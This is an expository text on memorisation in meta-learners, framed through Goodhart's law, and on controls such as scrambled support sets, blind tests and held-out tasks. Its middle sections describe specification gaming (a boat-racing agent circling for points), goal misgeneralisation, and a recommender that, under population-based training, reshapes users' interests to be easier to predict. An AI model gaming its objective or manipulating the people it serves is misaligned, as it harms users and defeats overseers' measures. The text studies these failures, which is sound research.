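When an agent faces a new task family, it has no stored solution for that exact task, but it may find the most similar training family and reuse its movements. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose training tasks that resemble the test tasks. METTA's internal summaries place new tasks near related training ones, although the clusters alone are not evidence of how the agent uses them.

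PointMaze provides better evidence of learning through exploration, because the goal is hidden and 24 of the start and goal combinations were new. Najar and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of places visited in consecutive episodes, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

| Agent | Share of maze visited | Overlap between episodes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 194.8 |
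| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427.3 |
| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373.4 |

ECET and TrMRL are transformer-based meta-learners. TrMRL visited the same places in every episode, a fixed habit like the one in Alchemy. The places METTA visited overlapped less between episodes, but the overlap was still high. Some overlap is desirable because an agent that has found the goal should return to it, so the measure is informative only alongside the smaller number of steps.

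When Najar and colleagues removed METTA's memory between episodes, its success on new families in ML10 was around 30%, so its higher score with that memory depends on evidence from earlier attempts. The 30% does not show how often the agent would succeed on a new family with no history, from the positions of the objects and the goal alone, because this version could still learn within an episode. The version that could not learn within an episode does not show this either, because it could still use earlier episodes.

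## In what sense this is Goodhart's law

A meta-learner can reach a low training loss without learning to adapt, for example by memorising the training tasks. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in 1975, when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more exactly, as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In meta-learning, the goal is the ability to adapt to new tasks, and the proxy is the loss on the training tasks. Memorisation fits this definition only if optimising the loss destroys its relationship with the ability to adapt.

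### The argument

1. The meta-training loss stands in for the ability to adapt. Designers want a low average loss over all the tasks the model might meet, but they can compute it only for the tasks they have.
2. Several functions reach a low loss on those tasks, and some of them do not adapt to new ones.
3. Training chooses among these functions by something other than the ability to adapt.
4. Lowering the training loss therefore need not improve adaptation, and can damage it.

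The two imagined prescription systems show that adapting and non-adapting functions can have the same low loss. Yin and colleagues found both kinds when they trained models to predict the poses of objects. Some runs ended in complete memorisation and others in successful adaptation. The outcome depended on the random starting weights, the noise in the gradients and, in some set-ups, the learning rate, none of which measures how well a model adapts.

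The conclusion contains a weaker and a stronger claim. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure further does not help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. The three premises support only the weak version. The strong version also requires that the memorising function has the lower training loss, or that training moves towards it for some other reason.

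### Is it only underspecification?

In the prescription example, both systems are right about every training patient, so both reach the lowest possible training loss. This is underspecification: the data do not determine which of several functions a model should learn. Goodhart's law usually concerns a measure that tracked the goal until someone optimised it, and no such breakdown seems to occur here.

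The objection is correct for exact ties, but these are rare in real training. In the pose experiment, models that memorised had a lower training error than models that used the support set. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a network estimates an angle from a single picture with an error of variance σ², independent between pictures. A memorising network has stored each training object's reference orientation exactly, so its expected squared error is σ². An adapting network has to estimate the reference orientation from the 15 labelled views in the support set, which adds σ²/15, or about 7%. Memorising therefore gives a slightly lower training error, although it leaves the network with no reference orientation for a new object.

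Turnbull and Simon see a paradox here: memorising is the best solution to the training objective, so a perfectly optimised model would fail on a new task.

The pose result is limited evidence because Yin and colleagues compared separately trained models rather than following one model as its loss fell. The result also depended on how they penalised memorisation. Lower training loss went with higher test error when they penalised the network's internal activations, but with lower test error when they penalised its weights, so the proxy worked in the second case.

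Longer training runs provide more direct evidence. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) studied transformers that could answer either from labelled examples in the context or from their weights. In-context learning appeared and later vanished while the training loss kept falling, even when the model could solve every task by reading the relevant label in the context. Earlier researchers had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) attributes a similar decline to a strategy that fits the training data better and slowly replaces the one that works on new data.

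In-context learning does not always decline. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* reports a synthetic experiment in which every example in the context was relevant and in-context learning never faded. On Omniglot characters, where only half the examples were relevant, it weakened after a few million steps but did not disappear. In general, the paper predicts that in-context learning fades when its error ends up higher than the error of answering from the weights. If so, the strong version of Goodhart's law would apply only under that condition.

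### Is it only a mismatch between training and test tasks?

Another objection is that the model fails because the test tasks differ from the training tasks, and that no training score would have predicted performance on them. This is true of the sine waves, where the code that identified the task became misleading at test time.

In the pose experiment, however, Yin and colleagues randomly split one collection of objects between training and testing. Raventós and colleagues drew their training and test regressions from the same distribution, and Gibson and colleagues did the same with Markov chains. The training tasks in these experiments differ from the test tasks only because they are a finite sample.

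A mismatch also cannot by itself explain why a model's ability on new tasks rises and then falls during a run, because the training and test tasks stay fixed while only the amount of training changes. A mismatch is also compatible with a Goodhart effect, since Manheim and Garrabrant count some failures of out-of-sample prediction as Goodhart effects.

### Is it only overfitting?

This objection is largely right. Gibson and colleagues themselves describe the ability to handle new chains, and its later loss, as a form of overfitting.

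A bound that Yin and colleagues proved shows what the model overfits to. It applies to a version of MAML that draws its weights from a learned distribution. With n training tasks and K queries per task, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new tasks ≤ training error + [ √(1/(2(K − 1))) + √(1/(2(n − 1))) ] × √( C + log(n(K + 1)/δ) ).

Here C measures how far the learned distribution of weights lies from one fixed before training. In the pose experiment n was 50 and K was 15, so the two terms in square brackets are about 0.19 and 0.10. More pictures of the same 50 objects would shrink the first term towards zero, but only more objects can reduce the second. The model is overfitting to a sample of tasks, and more data from each task cannot fully compensate for having few tasks.

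"Overfitting to the training tasks" and "a Goodhart effect" can therefore describe the same event. In ordinary overfitting, a score on a sample also stops tracking performance elsewhere. Calling the problem plain overfitting is risky mainly because it suggests the ordinary remedies, which did little for the conditional neural process in the pose experiment. Its test error of 8.48 fell to 6.86 with weight decay and to 7.73 with Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a distribution over the weights.

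### The four varieties

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones. Several can occur together. Extremal Goodhart fits memorisation best.

**Regressional Goodhart** happens because an imperfect measure contains noise as well as the goal. In the simplest model,

M = G + noise,

where M is the measure and G the goal. Suppose many trained models differ in their ability to adapt and in how well the training tasks happened to suit them, and that the two vary independently and equally. A model that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point above average in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, so it affects every meta-learner to some degree. But a higher score still predicts a higher ability. Regressional Goodhart explains why a training score flatters a model,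 and cannot explain why its ability declines with further training.

**Extremal Goodhart** happens when optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its relationship to the goal is different. For one form of it, a change of regime, Manheim and Garrabrant use the model

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a.

In the Markov-chain experiment, the threshold a corresponds to the lowest training loss that a network can reach without memorising. A lower loss mostly goes with better predictions for new chains above that level and worse predictions below it. The formula understates this change because G still rises with M past the threshold, whereas in the experiment the relationship reverses.

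**Causal Goodhart** requires an intervention that changes how the measure and the goal are connected. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' grades, which raises the measure without any learning. Adding a task code to a meta-learner's inputs is a similar intervention, because it lets the meta-learner reach a low loss without using the support set. Yin and colleagues added such a code on purpose, but a hospital could do so by accident if it left a patient number in every record. The causal variety explains little when the query identifies the task without anyone's intervention.

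**Adversarial Goodhart** requires an agent that has its own goals and exploits the measure. An ordinary meta-learner is not such an agent, because its weights move towards memorisation as a result of lowering the loss. Adversarial Goodhart would apply if, for example, a company found out which patients a hospital would use to evaluate the company's product and trained the product on their data.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

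*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines reward hacking, also called specification gaming, as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In the standard example, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners earned points at checkpoints and learned to circle endlessly to collect them instead of finishing the race.

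Anyone watching that agent in training could see that it was not racing, but the designers of a prescription system that memorises would find nothing wrong with its answers during training.

The boundary is less clear if the intended outcome is learning itself. Krakovna and colleagues also mention a student who copies another student's homework. The student may get every answer right but has not learned to produce them, which is very close to memorisation. Memorisation therefore counts as specification gaming if the designers wanted the model to learn from the support set, but not if they only wanted it to answer the training queries correctly.

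In goal misgeneralisation, a system's capabilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not, so it competently pursues the wrong goal. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, the agent did well by following an expert that visited them correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that visited them in the wrong order. The agent kept following the replacement, although it could observe that it was losing reward.

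A memorising prescription system usually fails on a new patient because it cannot use the patient's history, not because it skilfully pursues another goal. When a conditional neural process was given sine waves with a misleading code, it drew a smooth, accurate wave, but of the height the code indicated. This is closer to Shah and colleagues' example, since the model could be said to have kept its ability to draw waves but used the wrong rule for choosing them. But calling this a "goal" adds nothing to the explanation, because the model only maps inputs to outputs.

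### An outer loop that favours changing the task

A learner can also lower its loss by making the task easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that adding meta-learning to an otherwise well-behaved learner can lead it to do this. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing who its users are and what they like until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs.

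"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines an incentive as present if a behaviour would improve performance, and as revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. An incentive can be present but hidden. For example, a learner that only improves its current prediction cannot discover that today's recommendation makes tomorrow's users more predictable.

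Their meta-learning involves a single task, unlike few-shot learning, and the outer loop tunes the learning process. In population-based training, the main method they tested, many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the outer loop replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, so the intended prediction is always zero for both. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will have no variance at the next step and can be predicted perfectly. A prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 now and lowers it at the next step by the other number's full variance. The learner fails the test if it makes this trade-off.

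In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's current reward by half a point and lowers its reward at the next step by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test because it is improving its own future situation.

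Plain gradient-based learners passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training and a large population, they often failed, although the loss and the rewards had not changed. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between outer steps. One reason is that the outer loop compares learners after their earlier actions have had time to affect their rewards. Agents also cooperated when the experimenters replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over several steps.

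This cannot be the only reason, because population-based training caused failures even when it intervened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training also exploits a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to be in the better row of the table, and the outer loop copies it. A similar correlation can mislead a learner without meta-learning. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time.

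Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of an investment goes to whichever learner arrives next. With context swapping, results on both tests were close to those without an outer loop, except that small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The user base typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above about 60%, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit their influence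 on users. Context swapping did not work in this experiment.

The simulation was designed to contain these effects, so it provides little evidence of how much real recommenders change their users. It does show that the choice of training method can determine how a learner lowers its loss. The mechanism is closest to causal Goodhart because the successful learners changed the situation in which they were scored, whereas a memorising few-shot learner does not change its tasks.

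### How far Goodhart's law reaches

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that Goodhart's law applies very widely. They split the gap between a trained model and the ideal one into three errors: the network cannot represent the ideal function exactly, the training data are only a sample, and training stops before the optimum. They treat the sampling error as a second source of misspecification, alongside the difficulty of writing down what people want. On this view, every meta-learner that memorises a finite set of tasks is a case of Goodhart's law. They conclude that strong Goodhart effects are a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, and they call for a limit on optimisation because nobody can tell in advance where these effects will begin.

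Other results show that the law holds only under certain conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it depends critically on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. A harmful outcome is more likely when this distribution has long tails, meaning that very large gaps are not extremely rare. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on imperfect reward functions in small simulated environments, with increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. In their geometric explanation, the possible strategies form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the imperfect reward. When training reaches a face it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This is less likely the more closely the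 two rewards agree.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows that the starting point also matters. In one example, the true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, limited resources force a trade-off between them, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy leaves no beauty and a total of about 4.25, which is worse than starting with 3 of each (a total of 6) but better than starting with 2 of each (a total of 4). Neth proves that the true value must eventually fall below its starting level if some unmeasured feature matters so much that minimising it would always make things worse than they were at the start. Neth accepts that proxies can be useful before then.

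In meta-learning, too, a memorising model may still do better on new tasks than the untrained network it started from, because an untrained network cannot adapt to anything. Memorisation is clearly a loss only when compared with a model that adapts, such as the same network earlier in training.

Meta-learning is also an easier case than the one Maier and colleagues describe. They argue that the breaking point cannot be located because the true goal has no mathematical form. A meta-learner's goal often does have one, namely a low loss on new tasks, and designers can estimate that loss on held-out tasks. Rajendran and colleagues used held-out characters in this way to decide when to stop training in their Omniglot experiments. However, the estimate is only as good as the held-out tasks, and for a language model it is hard to know which tasks are new.

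## Tests that remove or scramble the support set

A poor score on held-out tasks shows that a model adapts badly but doesn't explain why. To test whether the model uses its support set, experimenters change the support set and keep the query fixed. If the model's answers don't change, it was getting them from the query and its weights.

### Four support sets for the same query

Suppose each task is one person's way of sorting messages into important and unimportant. The support set is a few messages the person has already sorted, and the query is a new message. A random guess is right half the time. The experimenter scores a model on the same queries under four conditions, giving it the person's own sorted messages, no sorted messages, another person's sorted messages, or the person's own messages with the labels shuffled.

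The percentages below are invented. The memoriser recognises the person from the query alone. The recogniser needs the text of the sorted messages to recognise the person, and then retrieves stored preferences. The learner works out the preferences from the labels.

| Model and tasks | Right support set | None | Another task's | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser, training tasks | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
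| Memoriser, new tasks | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Recogniser, training tasks | 95 | 50 | 50 | 95 |
| Recogniser, new tasks | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Learner, training tasks | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Learner, new tasks | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The scores within a row show whether the model depends on the support set. On the training tasks, the memoriser scores 95% whichever messages it receives. The recogniser drops to 50% with another person's messages, because it retrieves that person's preferences. Comparing a model's two rows shows whether its way of using the support set carries over to new people, and only the learner's does.

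Neither group of tasks is enough alone. On new people, the memoriser and the recogniser look identical. On training people, the recogniser and the learner differ clearly only when the labels are shuffled, and even that difference disappears if the recogniser has stored opposite labellings and needs the labels to choose between them. The new tasks can come from new people in the same source or, for a stricter test, from a dataset not used in training.

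Shuffling also has no effect if all the labels in a support set are the same. To rule this out, *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) confirms that each of its 400 test histories contains at least two different ratings and that every shuffle changes at least four ratings.

Accuracy can hide a change in behaviour, because a model can give different answers with two support sets and still get the same number right. Complete memorisation is defined in terms of the answers themselves, so it is worth counting how many change when the support set does.

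Experimenters still use these tests on new models. *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (2026) compares the most similar past examples with no examples, random ones, mismatched pairs and corrupted numbers. It puts the results on a common scale,

(E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E₅),

where E₀ is the error without examples, E₅ the error with the five most similar ones, and E the error in the condition of interest. A value of 0 means that the examples were no help, and 1 that they helped as much as the best five.

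Results with shuffled labels vary widely, as they did with random and flipped labels in language models. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), a small transformer's score fell from 78.3% to 49.6%, which is chance. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports that a model with 235 billion parameters scored 81.1% without examples and 57.5% with 32 shuffled ones, while the score of a model with 2 billion barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The larger model evidently relied more on the pairing of images and labels. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports that audio models transcribed speech less accurately after shuffling, but that they relied little on the pairing when there were only two or four possible labels.

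### Accuracy before adaptation

Testing MAML without a support set requires no extra experiment, because its starting weights already produce predictions for the queries before the gradient steps. The accuracy of these predictions is called the pre-update accuracy. Yin and colleagues measured it on the training tasks in their experiments with fixed class numbers.

| Tasks | Chance | Pre-update accuracy, training tasks | Accuracy after adaptation, new tasks |
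|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way, one drawing each | 5% | 99.2% | 7.8% |
| Omniglot, 20-way, five drawings each | 5% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way, one photograph each | 20% | 99.4% | 26.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way, five photographs each | 20% | 21.0% | 41.6% |

With one labelled drawing of each character in the support set, the model was 99.2% accurate on the training tasks before it adapted to those drawings. Adaptation could add at most 0.8 percentage points, so the support set had almost no role in training. The same is true of Mini-ImageNet with one photograph of each class.

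The results with five drawings are averages over very different runs. The standard deviation was 38.9 points for pre-update accuracy and 22.9 points for accuracy on new characters, so some runs probably memorised the tasks while others learned to adapt.

With five photographs, pre-update accuracy was close to chance, yet the model scored only 41.6% on new classes, compared with 51.0% for a simple method that gives each query the label of the most similar example. The model must have relied on the support set in training, because its training accuracy after adaptation was close to 100%. Its low score on new classes therefore looks more like learner overfitting than memorisation. Pre-update accuracy can't distinguish a recogniser from a learner, since both start near chance and improve once they have the examples.

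It is also uninformative when the tasks are mutually exclusive, because no starting weights can then do better than chance.

Rajendran and colleagues plotted accuracy before and after adaptation throughout training, along with accuracy on validation tasks. They used these curves to distinguish memorisation from learner overfitting in the two Mini-ImageNet runs that differed only in their random seed. When they numbered the classes at random, a wide gap opened between accuracy before and after adaptation, as in the run with learner overfitting, but higher training accuracy now came with higher validation accuracy.

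The seed alone determined which failure appeared, so a diagnosis from one run may not hold for another with the same data and settings. An average over runs could also mislead, as the 45.1% for Omniglot suggests.

### A shared prompt for adapting to users

Byrne and colleagues applied a wrong-support control to their system MUSE, a newer kind of meta-learner in which training changes only a prompt. The underlying language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has fixed weights. Each user is a task, and the support set is up to 24 of the user's past items with their labels. The model follows a shared prompt to condense this history into a short profile, or persona, containing a summary of the user's preferences, some examples and a few decision rules. It reads the persona before answering a query about that user.

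During meta-training, the model revises the shared prompt using cases where its personas led to wrong answers for some of the training users. MUSE keeps a revision if it does no worse on those users. At the end, it selects the prompt with the best score on a separate group of validation users.

The experiment used two benchmarks from LaMP, a collection of personalisation tests. In LaMP-2, the model predicts which of 15 categories a user would give a news article, and in LaMP-3, it predicts how many stars, from one to five, a user would give a product. Each benchmark had 40 training users, 30 validation users and 200 test users, with no overlap.

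One control skipped the meta-training and used the hand-written seed prompt that the meta-training had started from. The wrong-support control repeated the meta-training with users' histories swapped, so each training user's persona came from someone else's past items. Byrne and colleagues then tested the resulting prompt with the correct histories.

| Method | LaMP-2 accuracy | LaMP-3 average error, in stars |
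|---|---|---|
| No history | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Persona from a random other user | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Seed prompt | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| MUSE | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| MUSE trained on exchanged histories | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| Twenty relevant past items, no persona | 79.0% | 0.250 |

MUSE did slightly worse than its seed prompt on both benchmarks, and about as well as the version trained on exchanged histories. None of these differences was statistically significant. On ratings, showing the model 20 of the user's past reviews cut the error by about 40% compared with MUSE, a significant difference.

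Accuracy on LaMP-2 was about 10 points lower with personas from the wrong user than with MUSE's personas from the right one, so the histories affected the answers and this is not complete memorisation. But the model could already use the histories with the seed prompt, and meta-training added nothing measurable.

The prompts are consistent with this interpretation. On LaMP-2, 160 of the 200 test users got the same result, right or wrong, with the seed prompt, the MUSE prompt and the prompt from exchanged histories. Meta-training mostly reorganised the seed prompt into structured instructions and added general advice, such as looking for stable preferences.

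The validation score was also a poor guide to test accuracy. Across nine variants of the LaMP-2 experiment, accuracy averaged 9 points lower on test users than on validation users. The variant with the highest validation score, 87.2%, reached only 75.5% on test users. With 30 validation users, the best-scoring of many prompts probably owes its score partly to luck.

### Meta-objective collapse

Byrne and colleagues trace these results to a single cause, which they call meta-objective collapse. Let S_u be the history of user u and Q_u the queries about that user. The score that MUSE tries to raise is

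M(π) = average over users of score(π, S_u, Q_u),

where π is the shared prompt. The scrambled version gives every user another user's history, S_σ(u), but keeps the original queries:

M_σ(π) = average over users of score(π, S_σ(u), Q_u).

The objective has collapsed if M(π) ≈ M_σ(π) on the validation users. Byrne and colleagues argue that no optimiser can learn to adapt to users in this case, because the score is the same whether or not the history belongs to the user. The objective can only reward better general wording.

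The final LaMP-2 prompt scored 0.833 with the right histories and 0.800 with scrambled ones (p = 0.555). For LaMP-3, where 1 means no error, the scores were 0.896 and 0.883 (p = 0.622). A p-value of 0.555 means that if the histories made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than half the time.

However, this test used only 30 users with two queries each, so the LaMP-2 scores correspond to 50 and 48 right answers out of 60. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.0 to 11.7 percentage points.

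A standard rule, which *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses for its own null results, gives the smallest effect that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to pass it four times in five. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points or more. In the same study, the wrong persona had made results about 10 points worse on the 200 test users, so the validation test could easily have missed an effect of that size. For LaMP-3, the same calculation gives a minimum detectable difference of about 0.24 stars, and the wrong persona had made results 0.14 stars worse.

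*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends an equivalence test for such cases, which measures how large a difference the data can rule out rather than whether the difference is distinguishable from zero. For LaMP-2, the upper limit is roughly 3.3 + 1.645 × 4.3, or 10 points. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly treats a non-significant result as evidence only against effects large enough for the experiment to detect. If the variation between users stayed the same, detecting a 5-point effect on LaMP-2 would take about 170 validation users.

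The argument has another gap, because Byrne and colleagues compared M and M_σ for only one prompt at the end of meta-training. Equal scores would show that this prompt makes no use of the right history, but a different prompt that does use it could still score higher on the objective. In the invented table, the memoriser scores 50% on new people with either the right or the wrong messages, while the learner scores 90% on the same measure. The objective has collapsed only if M and M_σ are equal for every prompt the optimiser might try.

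The meta-training on exchanged histories is better evidence on this point because it covers the whole search for a prompt. The resulting prompt was only 2.5 points less accurate on LaMP-2, although the confidence interval allows a true disadvantage of up to 8.5 points. These results give good reason to doubt that MUSE learned to adapt, but weaker support for the study's explanation.

### Wrong user or wrong topic?

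Replacing a user's history with a random user's changes the topic as well as the owner. If someone who reads about politics is given the history of someone who reads about sport, accuracy may fall even if the model has learned nothing about either person's preferences.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) separated these effects on the same news task in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*. They trained a small network to compress six of a user's past articles into eight vectors, which a fixed language model read along with the query. They tested it on 1,605 queries from 323 users, with histories increasingly similar to the user's own. The most similar were assembled from other people's articles, matched to the user's in category and similar in text.

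| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Artificial history, matched in category | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, hidden only at test | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

Giving the model a random user's history instead of the correct one lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but a model trained without any histories was only 2.3 points worse than the full model. Most of the 10.1-point drop therefore came from the harm done by a misleading history, so the drop is weaker evidence of personalisation than its size suggests.

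Hiding the history only at test time made the benefit look twice as large, at 4.8 points. A model that always had a history in training has not learned to work without one, so it is a weak baseline.

Topic explains much of the penalty. When the model received the six category labels instead of the articles, the user's own labels outperformed a random user's by 8.7 points, or 86% of the original gap. The user's own history outperformed the artificial histories matched in category by only 0.9 points.

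The advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's also depended on whether the model had trained on that user. Romanova and colleagues split the users into two groups, trained on one and tested on both. The advantage was 3.2 points for users in the training group and 0.65 points for the others, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.2 for the latter. Using a random history still lowered performance for the unseen users by 7.9 points. The ordinary wrong-support control would therefore have suggested personalisation for these users, although the stricter comparison with a similar user's history showed no clear sign of it.

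Another of their experiments shows how a wrong history can become a shortcut. They permanently paired each user with a similar user's history and trained a model on these pairs. It scored 78.9% with the borrowed histories, almost as well as a model trained on the right ones, but fell to 76.1% when given the users' own. The model may have used the borrowed history to identify the user. Romanova and colleagues note that it may instead have learned from the articles in that history. Redrawing the pairs throughout training would prevent the model from identifying users this way.

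Other researchers have also used replacements that more closely resemble the original. *PRIME* (2025) replaces a user's profile with those of other users who are similar to varying degrees, and reports that every measure fell. *Less Is Personal* (2026) compares individual records in a user's history with equally relevant ones from other people. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), a study of recommender systems, swaps users only with others who are about equally active. The penalty for swapping was still inflated, because the component under test shared a source of user information with the rest of the system. The paper calls the shuffle control necessary but not sufficient.

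Scrambling can also create inputs that a model would never receive in practice. *Contrast Matters* (2026) therefore treats results on its shuffled examples as a stress test of how the model uses context, not as a prediction of its performance in real use.

### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

Benchmarks of visual understanding have a similar structure, where the picture corresponds to the support set and the question to the query. In a blind test, the model gets the questions without the pictures. In Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in a blind test on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level problems.

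A plain blind test measures what a model can already answer, but not what it could learn to answer from patterns in the questions. To measure the latter, Brown, Yang and colleagues trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and scored it on the rest. They repeated this with each fifth held out in turn, so that every question was scored.

On VSI-Bench, which asks about the size, number and position of objects in videos, training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7 without any video. One reason is that "2" is the right answer to more than half of the counting questions. On MMMU, training did not help, so GPT-4o's success there probably came from general knowledge.

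The plain test can miss such patterns completely. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored similarly on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5) and on MMStar (24.2), a benchmark whose designers had selected questions that require vision. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

These patterns can make a model's visual ability seem to have improved. When the researchers trained a video model on 10,000 questions similar to those in VSI-Bench, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them. As with the user histories, a fair baseline must be trained on the task without the input that the test removes.

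*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six visual benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and they often described pictures they had never received. Some of the remaining accuracy comes from lucky guesses. For example, a model that normally gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right would keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

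Asadi and colleagues then told one of the models, GPT-5.1, that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. An experimenter who removes a support set can likewise leave it out silently or tell the model it is missing. In the rating audit, for example, the model was told that no personal history was available. A drop in accuracy after such a message could come partly from more cautious answering.

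### When the support set has nothing to add

If a support set contains no useful information, a perfect learner and a memoriser will respond to scrambling in the same way. An experimenter therefore needs evidence that the correct support set could have helped before treating a null result as evidence of memorisation.

Results on LaMP-3 show why this evidence should come from more than one method. In the experiments by Romanova and colleagues, the average error in predicted ratings was 0.436 stars with the user's own history, 0.447 with no history and 0.446 with a random user's history. These differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. But the language model used by Byrne and colleagues halved its error, from 0.500 to 0.250, when it could read 20 relevant reviews by the same user. Past reviews probably did contain useful information about future ratings, but the compressed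 summary of six past items in the first experiments did not provide it.

Removing the support set sometimes removes information needed to answer the query. For example, a language model might learn to predict its own behaviour after further training. The support set is a sample of questions and answers from one field, such as slightly harmful career advice, and the query is a question from another field, such as finance. The correct answer is whatever the model would say about finance after training on the career advice.

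An experiment with 100 fields of advice compared such predictors with two baselines made from the correct answers. One baseline ignored the training field, by shuffling the answers to each field's questions across all the training fields. The other ignored the field of the questions in the same way. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the baseline that ignored the training field predicted almost perfectly how harmful the answers would be, because what the model had trained on barely affected its behaviour. Even an ideal predictor would therefore have lost almost no accuracy if its support set had been scrambled. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the trained predictor beat both baselines, which required using the examples from the training field.

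## Tests with new tasks, and evidence from inside the network

Scrambling the support set shows whether a model uses it, but not whether the model can learn a new task. Testing that requires tasks absent from training, and the result depends heavily on where those tasks come from. Researchers have also looked inside networks to see how they produce their answers.

### What to hold back

Suppose again that each task is one person's way of sorting messages, and an experimenter has 50 sorted messages from each of 100 people. In the usual supervised learning test, the experimenter would train on 40 messages per person and test on the other ten. A memoriser passes this test because its stored rule for each person also works on that person's new messages. Holding back more messages would only measure more precisely how well it applies those stored rules.

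The experimenter could instead hold back all the messages from ten people. Neither a memoriser nor a recogniser has stored rules for these people, so a high score is evidence of learning. The evidence is weaker if people sort their messages in only a few ways, because a recogniser can then match each new person to someone in the training data and reuse that person's rule. A strict test needs new people whose rules are also absent from the training data.

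### New tasks from the same source or a different one

Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, distinguish between in-distribution tests, whose tasks come from the same random source as the training tasks, and out-of-distribution tests, whose tasks do not. They argue that most few-shot image benchmarks are out-of-distribution tests, although researchers often discuss them as if they were in-distribution.

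Splitting the classes at random differs from splitting the tasks at random. On Mini-ImageNet, for example, training tasks draw from 64 of the 100 classes and test tasks draw from 20 others. If all tasks, training and test, instead drew five classes at random from the full 100, only about one in ten would stay within the 64 training classes. The chance of ten such tasks in a row would be about one in ten billion, and meta-training uses thousands of tasks.

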